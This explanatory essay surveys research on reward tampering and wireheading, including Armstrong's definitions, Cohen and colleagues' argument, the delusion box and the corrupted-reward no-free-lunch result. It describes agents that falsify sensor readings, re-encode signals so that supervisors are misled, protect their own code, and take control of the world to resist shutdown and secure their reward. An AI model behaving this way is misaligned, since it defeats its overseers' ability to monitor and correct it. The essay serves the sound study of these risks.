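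A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so they also trained alignment maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items matched in both pairs or neither, rather than in just one. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, accuracy for two of the proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. This drop would normally suggest where in the network the relevant variables are. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

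For a third algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the layers seemed to contain the necessary information.

Their second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete a sentence that introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, with the recipient's name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. But a non-linear map could align the proposed algorithm with models of every size, including the two that never learned it. For models with random weights, the alignment reached 100% accuracy.

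The largest model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance, approaching perfect only once the model was fully trained. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A network that can't do the task can't be using the algorithm to solve it, so much of the accuracy before step 3,000 must come from the map itself.

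Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues suggests a way to catch such maps. They trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. Its accuracy was low, so it had not captured a general way of tracking who receives what. But it did work on new sentences with familiar names, and the researchers can't yet explain why it generalised that far.

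### Looking for reward in a trained network

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward register is outside the network, in the program that trains it, and engineers can read it directly. A representation of reward inside the network would instead be something like a prediction of future reward or an estimate of how well things are going. Suppose a researcher claims to have found one in a network that controls the sorting robot. The researcher has a map that takes the activations after each drop and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and swapping these values between runs changes the robot's next move as predicted.

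If the map could have been any function, this is very weak evidence. The activations may retain enough information about the camera image for the map itself to compute where the part landed. The network would then be like the robot's log, which contains the outcome of every drop but plays no part in learning. A map this powerful could also output a high reward after every failure, and the free-reward argument would seem to work inside the network.

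The obvious safeguard is to allow only simple maps, but researchers haven't agreed on how simple they should be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps avoid the trivial result but may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same dispute over probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never resolved it.

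*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored them in a clearly non-linear way. But it states that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a variable that affects its output. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable place to start for language models, though researchers may have found no counterexamples partly because they have mostly looked with linear tools.

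The researcher can also run the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map finds a reward there too, the original result is not evidence of anything the network learned. Another check is to test the map on new kinds of outcome. A map fitted to metal and plastic parts should still work for glass jars if it has found something as general as reward. Neither check requires knowing in advance how the network encodes reward, but passing them doesn't prove that the network uses the encoding.

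Even a linear map that passed every check would not establish whether a high value works as a reward or a penalty. Linear maps include reflections, which turn a coordinate that rises with success into one that falls with it, and both versions get the same accuracy. To find out which it is, the researcher would have to raise the value and see whether the robot becomes more or less likely to choose the actions associated with it.

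## Whose purpose decides what the signal means

Raising a value inside a network shows how that value affects the robot's choices, but not what the value is for. People who accuse an agent of cheating usually have in mind a purpose that the reward was supposed to serve. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argues that the accusation makes no sense without one, since behaviour counts as wireheading only relative to a goal that someone wants to achieve.

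### The inspector's button

Suppose researchers have built an AI and invited a person to help test it. The person is supposed to press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on whether they press it. Then the AI tricks them into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

Armstrong then replaces the person with a meddlesome government inspector, whom the researchers want to press the button and leave. The same software does the same thing, but now it has done what its builders wanted, because their real goal was to get someone to press the button. In the first version, the button stood in for their real goal of good behaviour.

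In both versions, if the trick would have worked however badly the AI had behaved, the button press carries no information about the AI's behaviour. An experimenter could check this by making the AI misbehave and seeing whether the inspector still presses the button. The researchers' goal only determines whether they needed that information.

The inspector also has a purpose, which Armstrong's example leaves out. Governments send inspectors to find out how a system behaves, and the trick spoils that test equally in both versions. In the second version, the AI has wireheaded relative to the government's goal and succeeded relative to the researchers' goal. These verdicts don't contradict each other because they judge the AI against different goals.

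The two goals can belong to one person. In a comment on the post, Gordon Seidoh Worley suggested that heroin doesn't feel like wireheading to an addict, because the addict is getting what they want, and that it only looks like wireheading to someone who judges the addict's values or takes the perspective of evolution. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that people with much milder addictions, such as his own to the news, can do things they don't want to do, whether beforehand, at the time or afterwards.

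### Domes around the barometers

Armstrong later proposed a definition in *Defining AI wireheading*. An agent has some goal G, which its designers may never have written down. It wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that is there to measure G and that no longer does so afterwards. Armstrong tests the definition on an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure:

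| What the AI does | What it manipulates | Wireheading? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | The counter | Yes |
| Alters the wire that feeds the counter | The wire | Yes |
| Threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire | Their reports | Yes |
| Makes all the world's barometers show high pressure | The barometers | Yes |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | The air next to the barometers | Yes |
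| Builds one dome around the planet and pumps in air | The whole atmosphere | No |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | The whole atmosphere | No |

Under the small domes, each barometer still correctly measures the pressure of the air around it, just as the gridworld camera correctly recorded the picture taped to its lens. But the barometers were there to measure the pressure outside the domes, and the pressure inside is no longer the same.

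Armstrong counts the carbon dioxide as a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI hasn't done what people wanted. He doesn't count it as wireheading, because the AI has changed the world on the same scale as its goal. If the goal was only to raise the pressure, the barometers still measure it correctly, so the definition excludes this case even without the word "narrow". But if the goal was to give people better weather, the readings would rise while the weather became deadly, and only the scale of the change would distinguish this case from the small domes.

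"Narrow" is a matter of degree. If 10,000 barometers each had a dome covering one square metre, the domes would cover a hundredth of a square kilometre of the Earth's surface, which is roughly 510 million square kilometres. If the domes grew to about 51,000 square kilometres each and merged, they would cover the whole planet. Armstrong accepts that there must be ambiguous cases in between.

Whether a channel counts as narrow also depends on how broad the goal is. Armstrong doubts that the boat circling in *CoastRunners* was wireheading, because steering around and hitting targets is most of what that game involves. In *SimCity*, where the score is supposed to reflect taxes, population, amenities and many other things, an agent that raised its score by going in circles would come closer to wireheading.

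One commenter denied that the growing domes are a problem for the definition. The commenter argued that no reasonably simple goal lies between one that leads to small domes and one that leads to a single large dome, and would lead an agent to build medium-sized ones. A gradual change in the goal can cause a sudden change in the best plan. For example, suppose each plan gets one score for barometer readings and another for outdoor pressure, after subtracting building costs, and the agent's goal is a weighted average of the two:

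| Plan | Readings score | Outdoor score | 80% weight on readings | 50% weight on readings | 20% weight on readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small domes | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Medium domes | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| One dome | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

When the weight on readings falls past 50%, the best plan switches from small domes to one dome, and medium domes are never best. But this result depends on the scores. An AI with the simple goal of raising the air pressure in cities might well build a dome over each city. Even if no agent ever built medium domes, we could still ask whether building them would be wireheading. The commenter's argument is about which plans agents would choose, so it can't make the word "narrow" precise.

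Another commenter asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other ways of exploiting a flawed measure, since the remedy is always a reward function that matches the real goal. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies. For instance, installing more barometers would make it harder to put domes around them all, but wouldn't stop the AI from rewriting its counter.

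### Relative to a goal, or a matter of opinion

In a comment on Armstrong's first post, Everitt asked whether the claim was analogous to the "stance-dependency" of agents and intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances an observer can take toward a system. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win. On a stance-dependent view, we call the computer an agent partly because it is useful to assume that it wants to win. Armstrong replied that the two ideas were analogous "to some extent".

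The analogy is weaker than it looks. Two observers can take different stances towards the chess computer without either being wrong. But if they agree on a goal and disagree about whether a measurement still tracks it, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, a train that arrives at 10:05 can be late by one timetable and early by another, but once the timetable is chosen, whether the train is late doesn't depend on what the passengers think.

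Tampering is relational in the same way. Whether the weather AI has wireheaded relative to the goal of raising outdoor pressure doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the AI. Everitt and colleagues' definition also makes the verdict relative, to the conditions under which the designer meant the reward function to work. We still have to settle which goal to use. If an observer could simply choose one, the verdict would be arbitrary, because the observer could clear the weather AI of tampering just by declaring that the goal had always been high readings.

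Armstrong suspects that other problems in AI safety, such as keeping an AI's side effects small and making sure that people can correct it, are also relative to a goal. He thinks that solving these problems requires at least a partial account of what people value.

### Designers, history and present use

An observer's choice of goal would be less arbitrary if some fact about the signal determined its purpose. That fact might be what the designer intended, the history that produced the mechanism, or what the learner now does with the signal.

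The obvious source of a machine's purpose is its designer's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a computer's trackpad, whose function might be what its designer or its user intended it to do. But designers and users can want different things, and a designer may have had no intention about a situation that never occurred to them.

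Historical accounts started with living things, which have no designer. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines the function of a thing by how it came to exist. Roughly, a thing has a proper function F if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- Something else produced it as a means of doing F, and that producer itself has the function of doing F.

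The first condition gives a heart the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners' genes to spread. The second condition gives what Millikan calls derived proper functions. It covers many artifacts, because people make them for a purpose, so a designer's intention can be part of the history that determines an artifact's function.

Defining a thing's function by its history has the advantage of explaining how the thing can fail. A broken can opener still has the function of opening cans, even though it can't open any. That function doesn't come from its present abilities, because it has none of the relevant ones, or from its resemblance to working can openers, since a piece of driftwood that looks just like an oar is not an oar. Similarly, a reward reader that returns 1 for every voltage is faulty because someone built it to distinguish successes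 from failures.

In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) use proper functions to explain what a signal means. A sender produces the signal, and a receiver adjusts its behaviour in response. The two must share a function, which can come from natural selection, reinforcement learning or deliberate design. If using the signal helps the receiver, the signal describes whatever outside condition explains this success. In the sorting robot, the writer is the sender, and the learner and its reader together are the receiver. As the robot was built, 5 volts describes a correct drop, because treating it as a sign of one helps the learner to sort.

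A second signal, the reward prediction error, comes later on the same path. The learning update computes it by subtracting the robot's estimate from the reward. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain show a similar pattern, firing more when a monkey gets fruit juice it did not expect and less when juice it expected doesn't come. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that such a signal both describes how far the expected reward differs from the current feedback and instructs the system to revise the expectation up or down in proportion.

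If the robot expects 0.5 and receives 1, the error is +0.5, and the estimate should rise. If only the reader has swapped its voltages, a failure gives the learner 1, and the error is again +0.5. In Shea's terms this error is correct, because the feedback was 0.5 higher than the estimate. The mistake is in the feedback, which no longer depends on the part as the designer wanted.

The third source, present use, does not depend on how the mechanism came about. Millikan's *Biofunctions* contrasts proper functions with the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 notion of function. For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system. Clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although nothing designed or selected them for it. But the investigator has to choose which ability to explain. A washing machine can clean clothes, warm a room and rattle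 the dishes in a cupboard, and its motor contributes differently to each.

If we choose the ability of the robot's learner to update its estimates, the function of a voltage is whatever that voltage does to the estimates. This fits the earlier finding that an observer can't give the robot a higher reward by renaming its voltages. But this definition of function doesn't allow for malfunction. As Millikan points out, the water cycle can't malfunction, because a function in Cummins's sense is only what a part is disposed to do. If the reader returns 1 for every voltage, every voltage has the function of delivering a reward of 1. If we chose the ability to learn sorting instead, this reader would contribute nothing to it, but that still wouldn't mean that the reader ought to contribute.

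Defining purpose by history has the opposite weakness. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that comes into being by chance. Its heart pumps blood but has no proper function, because it has the wrong history. An accidental double of the sorting robot would likewise learn from its successes just as the original does, yet nothing it did to its wiring could count as spoiling the reward process, because none of its parts would have a purpose. Millikan accepts this kind of result and compares the double to fool's gold, which has the features people use to recognize gold but not its underlying nature. This may be right about purpose, but it would be a poor account of what reward the accidental robot receives, because we can find that out from its learning update alone.

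A more practical problem is that an agent has more than one history. In one of Pain and Mann's examples, a rat learns to press a lever because food follows, and this reinforcement gives its tendency to press the lever a proper function. By the same reasoning, the agents in REALab that learned to push the reward blocks acquired a tendency whose proper function was to push them. Selection gave the blocks the function of carrying the true reward, and it also produced the habit that stopped them from carrying it. Anyone who uses history to show that these agents tampered therefore has to choose the blocks' history over the habit's.

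### A monitor with the old code

The three sources give different verdicts when more than one reader depends on the same signal. Suppose the sorting robot makes a matched re-encoding, so that 0 volts now stands for success and 5 volts for failure. A technician has a display connected to the same wire, and nobody has told them about the change. The display still shows "success" at 5 volts and "failure" at 0 volts. For batches of ten parts, it gives these results:

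| Parts sorted correctly | Robot's total reward | Successes on the display |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The robot learns exactly as before, but as it improves, it looks worse to the technician, who might replace a good gripper or shut down the robot just as it has mastered the task.

The technician could do more damage by trying to correct the robot. Suppose the robot starts throwing parts across the room, and the technician holds the wire at 0 volts to withhold the reward. This would have lowered the robot's estimate for throwing from 0.5 to 0.45 under the old code, but under the new code it raises the estimate to 0.55, so the technician is training the robot to throw parts.

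The technician's belief that the robot sorted only three parts correctly is false on any account of what gives a signal its meaning. The accounts differ on whether the wire has failed to do its job.

If we go by the designer's intention, the answer depends on what the designer wanted the wire to do. If it was meant to inform both the learner and the technician, the re-encoded signal still serves the learner but misleads the technician. If it was meant only for the learner, and the technician attached the display later, the re-encoding defeats the user's purpose but not the designer's. The designer might also have specified the code itself, for instance by writing in the manual that 5 volts means success. The robot would then have broken the specification even if nobody ever looked at the display.

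The historical account can give two answers about the robot's own reader. Millikan says that biological traits usually have a series of functions, each of which helps to bring about the next, and that no single one is ever *the* function. If we treat the robot's parts the same way, the reader has the immediate function of turning 5 volts into 1 and the more distant function of rewarding successes. After the re-encoding, it no longer turns 5 volts into 1, but it still rewards successes.

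The cause of the re-encoding also matters. If the robot has a maintenance routine designed to find better codes for the same reward, the new code can have a derived function that comes from that routine. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that such derived functions are indispensable to historical accounts, partly because they can cover new traits that appear within one organism's lifetime. If a lightning strike swapped both ends of the wire instead, the new code would work equally well, but it would have no derived function of its own because no such routine produced it.

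The historical account can explain how the display fails without being broken. According to Millikan, a thing with nothing wrong with it may still be unable to perform its function because the conditions that used to support that function are missing. The display still responds to 5 volts as its maker planned, but the writer no longer uses the code that made this response useful.

On an account like Pain and Mann's, whether the wire itself misinforms the technician depends on whether the writer and the display have a shared function. They do if someone designed them to work together, in which case 0 volts falsely signals to the technician that the part landed in the wrong bin. If the technician connected the display without the designer's knowledge, they were more like an eavesdropper, relying on a correlation that nobody had committed to maintaining.

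If meaning depends on the learner's present use, 0 volts now means success, and the wire has no fault. That is right about the reward, but it ignores the technician. We could instead consider the technician's ability to supervise the robot, to which the wire no longer contributes. But present use gives no reason to prefer the technician's ability over the learner's, or to say that the wire ought to support either.

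All three accounts can therefore accept that the learner still gets the right reward for each part. They disagree about what the signal must do for a second reader, and only the designer's intention or the history of the display can show that the wire was supposed to serve the technician. This is a reason not to look for a single source of meaning. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, also favours pluralism about what gives representations their content, though he does not discuss this case.

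The re-encoding doesn't fit Armstrong's definition of wireheading either. The robot has manipulated a narrow channel, and the technician's display no longer measures how well it sorts. But the definition requires the agent to do this *instead of* moving towards the goal, and the robot is still sorting seven parts out of ten. If the technician's goal is to know what the robot is doing, the re-encoding does fit the definition, because it makes that goal harder to reach. The robot may have tampered with its supervision but not its reward.

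The writer-reader test can cover the second reader too. Let M be the rule that the display uses to turn a voltage into a report. If φ is the translation from the old code to the new one, the display stays correct only if its rule changes to

M′(v) = M(φ⁻¹(v))

An engineer could do this by rewiring the display. But it would also be enough to tell the technician to read "failure" as "success" and vice versa, and to hold the wire at 5 volts when they want to withhold a reward. This would only be a relabelling. Relabelling had no effect in the robot's notes, but it has one here because the technician uses the labels to decide what to do.

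## Which event in the causal chain is the reward

The robot's reward could be a part landing in the correct bin, the number that its reader returns, or the change that this number makes to the robot's stored estimates. The technician with the display wants to know where the parts landed, while the robot's learner uses only the number. When everything works, the three occur together, because a correct drop produces a reading of 1, which raises an estimate. But if the robot covers its camera with a picture of a correctly sorted part, the reading is still 1 and the estimate for covering the camera rises, even though no part has landed in the bin.

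### A number on a box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne compare the first two candidates in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explains their thought experiment on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, so measuring the world badly is not a problem. A camera points at the box, a program recognises the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world and has to learn how its actions affect the number.

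Two models explain its rewards equally well. According to the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. According to the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. Cohen borrows the terms from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about why a perception is about a distant object and not the nearby stimulus. The agent's past rewards can't decide between the models if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. A sheet of paper with a different number on it can:

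| | Box | Camera | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When an interviewer asked where the reward comes from, Cohen replied that both models are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. Both would then fit the agent's records equally well, but the mechanism also determines what would happen in cases the records don't cover. Even on the first day, the agent would have received 0.9 if someone had held up the paper, so the distal model was already wrong about that case.

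The paper rules out only the box model. Cohen mentions other models, such as one in which the reward is the number sent down a wire after the program has processed the image. That model also predicts 0.9 here, so an experimenter would have to intervene on the program or the wire to distinguish it from the camera model. They could keep intervening on later steps in the chain until they reached the number that the learning update uses.

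### Six assumptions

Cohen and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run this kind of test and then take control of the camera's reading. Their argument depends on six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition, Cohen also estimates how likely each assumption is to fail for at least a certain share of extremely advanced agents:

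| Assumption | What it adds to the argument | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human | The agent considers both models | 10%, for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It has a reason to find out which model is right | 40%, for at least 40% of agents |
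| 3. It doesn't find the distal model far more plausible from the start | The proximal model is worth testing | 25%, for at least 35% of agents |
| 4. The test costs little | The agent runs it and drops the distal model | 30%, for at least 30% of agents |
| 5. Securing lasting control over the reading is possible | There is a plan for the agent to find | 15%, for at least 10% of agents |
| 6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents | People can't stop the plan | 5%, for at least 1% of agents |

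These figures apply to agents whose makers don't deliberately avoid the assumptions. They are Cohen's judgements, and he made them more optimistic than his real views. He gives a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption.

The second, third and fourth assumptions work together, as a small calculation shows. Suppose holding up the paper costs the agent 0.1 in lost reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then keep its reading at 1 instead of 0.4, which gains 0.6 on each of the n steps that remain. If p is the probability it gives the proximal model, the test is worthwhile when

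p × 0.6 × n > 0.1

With p at one in a hundred and 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 6. With p at one in a billion and five steps left, it is practically zero, and Cohen agrees that an agent in that position shouldn't run the test. At the same p, however, the test becomes worthwhile if the agent has about 170 million steps left. A long enough future can therefore outweigh a strong initial preference for the distal model, unless the agent discounts later rewards.

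After the test, the agent's best plan is to make sure nothing ever interferes with the number the camera sees. Cohen thinks it would take over the world if it could, because people would otherwise switch it off. It would also keep removing smaller risks, even if an action only reduced the chance of losing its maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, since nothing in its objective penalizes the effort. In an article for The Decoder, the three authors conclude that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

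### Objections to the argument

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win at chess" is a much simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer on it and a program that records wins. A rational agent would spend no time testing the second model, which would also be hard to test with pawn moves. But an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

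An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that the designer would need some signal to tell the agent this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a new proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This model also fits all the training data. Cohen grants that many such complications might make every proximal model too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like people to study the idea.

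The interviewer also objected that an agent able to defend itself against comets could more easily edit its own code. Cohen answered that setting a memory cell to its maximum would not be enough even for an agent that cared only about that cell, because somebody might shut it down the next day. The interviewer still expected the agent to edit its code first. He may be right about the order, but the objection doesn't support the distal model, because an agent following either plan would disregard the number on the box.

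The second assumption doesn't have to hold either, and Cohen himself designed an agent that violates it. An agent that maximizes only its next reward also has little to gain from a test whose benefits come later.

Predicting the reward is different from wanting it. An agent could learn from the sheet of paper which event determines the number that arrives and still care about the number on the box, just as a driver who discovers that the fuel gauge is stuck on full still wants petrol in the tank. Cohen's conclusion holds for an agent that always picks the actions its best model predicts will bring the most reward. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

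### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents would do if they could write their own observations. Their agents are mathematical ideals that weigh up every computable environment consistent with what they have observed, so no real computer could run them. Between each agent and its surroundings is a delusion box, which stands for any means of altering one's own inputs. Each action has two parts: one acts on the surroundings, and the other is a program for the box. If e is what the surroundings produce and d is the program, the agent observes

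o = d(e)

At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four types of agent that differ in what gives them utility, the quantity they try to maximise:

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward included in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts |
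| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Produces a series it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use, because its own output teaches it nothing about its surroundings |

The agents don't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to its existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most r̄ if there is a box and 1 if there isn't, which averages P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

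P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.7 per step, like a robot that sorts seven out of ten parts correctly, would start using the box once it was about 77% sure the box existed. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if the real goal takes five steps and a fake one takes two, a probability above 1/8 is enough.

The reinforcement-learning agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it can still monitor its surroundings, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so blind themselves. This difference matters when the surroundings can rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the only replacement is a simple program that sets the observed reward to 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent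 whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it already has all the reward it can get and only has to protect its supply. Cohen's agent reaches a similar position after the test with the paper.

Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments, not theorems and proofs, and much of the outcome follows from how they defined the agents. The first three agents get utility from their observations alone, so they have no reason to prefer a true observation to a false one. Hibbard responds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by defining utility over the agent's model of its environment.

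### Two worlds with identical rewards

An agent that wanted the distal reward would still have to learn what it was. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showed that the signal alone can't provide this. Like the later REALab model, theirs adds to an MDP a corruption function C that depends on the state s:

observed reward = C(s, true reward)

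The true reward is the one the designer intended, so corruption includes gaming, such as the boat circling in *CoastRunners*, as well as tampering with the signal.

Suppose the sorting robot has two options at each step, sorting a part or covering its camera, and always observes a reward of 1. The true rewards could be those of either world in this table:

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
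|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts a part | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, the designer wants sorted parts, but the reward program also rewards covering the camera by mistake. In world B, the designer wants the camera covered, perhaps to keep dust off the lens, but a bug makes the program reward sorting too. The robot's observations are identical in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it sorts on k steps out of ten and covers the camera on the rest, its true reward is k in world A and 10 − k in world B, which always add up to 10.

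A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for its world. Our robot can't keep its regret below 5 in both worlds, and the best it can do is spend half its time on each option. The worst possible regret is 10. Everitt and colleagues prove the same result in general and call it a no-free-lunch theorem. If every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, each world has a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. A policy that earns more true reward in one world therefore earns less by the same amount in the other, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

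Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't always help. In both of the robot's worlds, exactly one option has a corrupt reward, so telling the robot "at most one is corrupt" would not help it work out which world it is in. An agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence of the true one can also fail badly when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with at most two corrupt states in which such an agent does as badly in the long run as one that maximizes the observed reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, each agent can lose 0.9 per step.

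An ordinary learner finds out the reward of a state only by being in it. If covering the camera produces a false reading, the robot gets that reading whenever it checks. The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state without being in it, for example from a supervisor's evaluation or from stories about what people value. In one example, two states are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the rewards the agent observes there. If an ordinary learner observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). But if the agent can observe the rewards of both states from each state, and gets (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

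Two reports are enough here only because they agree. If they disagreed, the agent couldn't tell which to believe. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every state, it can observe the reward either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that can be corrupt. If at most one place can be corrupt, three reports are enough, because the majority must be right. If the sorting robot learned from a safe place that covering the camera is worth 0, that one report would rule out world B.

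This works when errors depend on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor, but not when every report contains the same mistake. If a supervisor wrongly values covered cameras, the robot would get the same wrong report from every location and have no correct ones to check it against.

### Reward as a change to the agent

In both Cohen's argument and the delusion box, reward is something an agent tries to get. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions this. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that receives a 1 after a correct drop becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. With enough training, the robot will sort well, but its policy need not represent the wire, the camera or the number 1. "The robot's reward" could then refer to something in the training process and not to the robot's goal, if it has one.

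The point is clearest for methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After training a robot this way, an engineer can cut the reward wire and the robot will go on sorting, because the policy never took the reward as an input. The point is less clear for the simple learner that keeps a running estimate for each action, since its estimates are predictions of reward. But that learner has no model of where the reward comes from, which affects whether it will ever cover its camera.

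Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.7 for sorting and 0 for covering the camera, which it has never tried. It always chooses the action with the higher estimate, so it keeps sorting, although covering the camera would give it a reward of 1 every time. If a technician's coat accidentally made it cover the camera once, the estimate for covering would rise only to 0.1. The estimate would rise above 0.7 only after twelve such accidents. An agent that planned with the proximal model could cover the camera the first time it had the chance.

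On Turner's account, agents could still tamper with their reward. Most learners occasionally try unfamiliar actions, and if one of those actions is tampering, reinforcement can make it a habit. But on this account, changing the reward process and changing the agent's goal are separate events. Someone could rewrite the reward program without immediately changing what a trained policy aims for, and a policy that aimed for sorted parts would have no reason to rewrite the program.

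### Learning an unfamiliar game

In his essay, Cohen answers objectors who similarly think that advanced agents won't try to maximise reward. He concedes that an agent can become superhuman at chess just by trying to win. But he asks them to imagine an agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first attempts at each game finding out what produces reward and the rest producing it. Cohen thinks this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that had learned this strategy would try it in other settings too.

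The objectors replied that such an agent could, as people do, start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and update them. Cohen considers this the same strategy, because the agent measures success by reward.

Both sides also appeal to the example of humans, who mostly don't devote their lives to stimulating their own dopamine systems. Cohen says this is evidence about reinforcement learners only if humans learn their goals purely by reinforcement. He denies that they do, citing sexual attraction, which people feel before any experience could have rewarded it. If he is right, humans' lack of interest in stimulating their dopamine systems might come from instincts that an artificial agent would lack. That would weaken the human example as evidence, but wouldn't show that an artificial agent would pursue reward.

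The video games support Cohen's argument best when the agent observes its reward while it plays and needs to use it to work out the game. In many training methods, however, the policy never observes the reward, which is only used to adjust the policy afterwards. An agent trained this way could learn to study the score on the screen without forming any aim about the separate reward that trains it. The score on the screen is then part of the state, and the training reward could differ from it.

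Recent experiments fit neither side perfectly. In 2026, Metoyer trained agents with a working reset button, and they mostly failed at their task, although doing the task would have earned them more reward. They may have been poor at pursuing reward, and Cohen's claim is about far more capable agents. In the 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent that planned ahead did learn to block the camera, but over many training episodes, so the behaviour could be a plan to get reward or a habit that reward had reinforced.

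An experimenter could distinguish a plan from a habit by giving a trained agent a way to raise its reward that it had never used in training, and enough information to work out the effect. An agent that plans for reward should use it straight away, whereas a habit would form only after repeated rewards. Experiments in which language models can alter their own graders come close to this test, provided that training hadn't already rewarded similar changes.

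### What the covered camera earns

Suppose the robot stops sorting and keeps its camera covered for ten steps. It learns with the usual update, and its estimate for covering the camera starts at 0:

| Candidate for the reward | Total over ten steps | What the robot has done |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the correct bin | 0 | Given up reward and falsified the report of it |
| Number the reader returns | 10 | Gained reward by interfering with its source |
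| Change in the estimate, while learning | +0.65 | Trained itself to cover the camera |
| Change in the estimate, with learning switched off | 0 | Nothing to its reward |

If the reward is the parts in the bin, covering the camera is a mistake by the robot's own standard, and a robot that understood this would leave the lens alone. If the reward is the number from the reader, covering the camera brings the robot reward, so a capable planner has a motive to do it. The robot has manipulated the process in both cases if its designer's conditions include an unobstructed camera, but the manipulation brings it reward only in the second.

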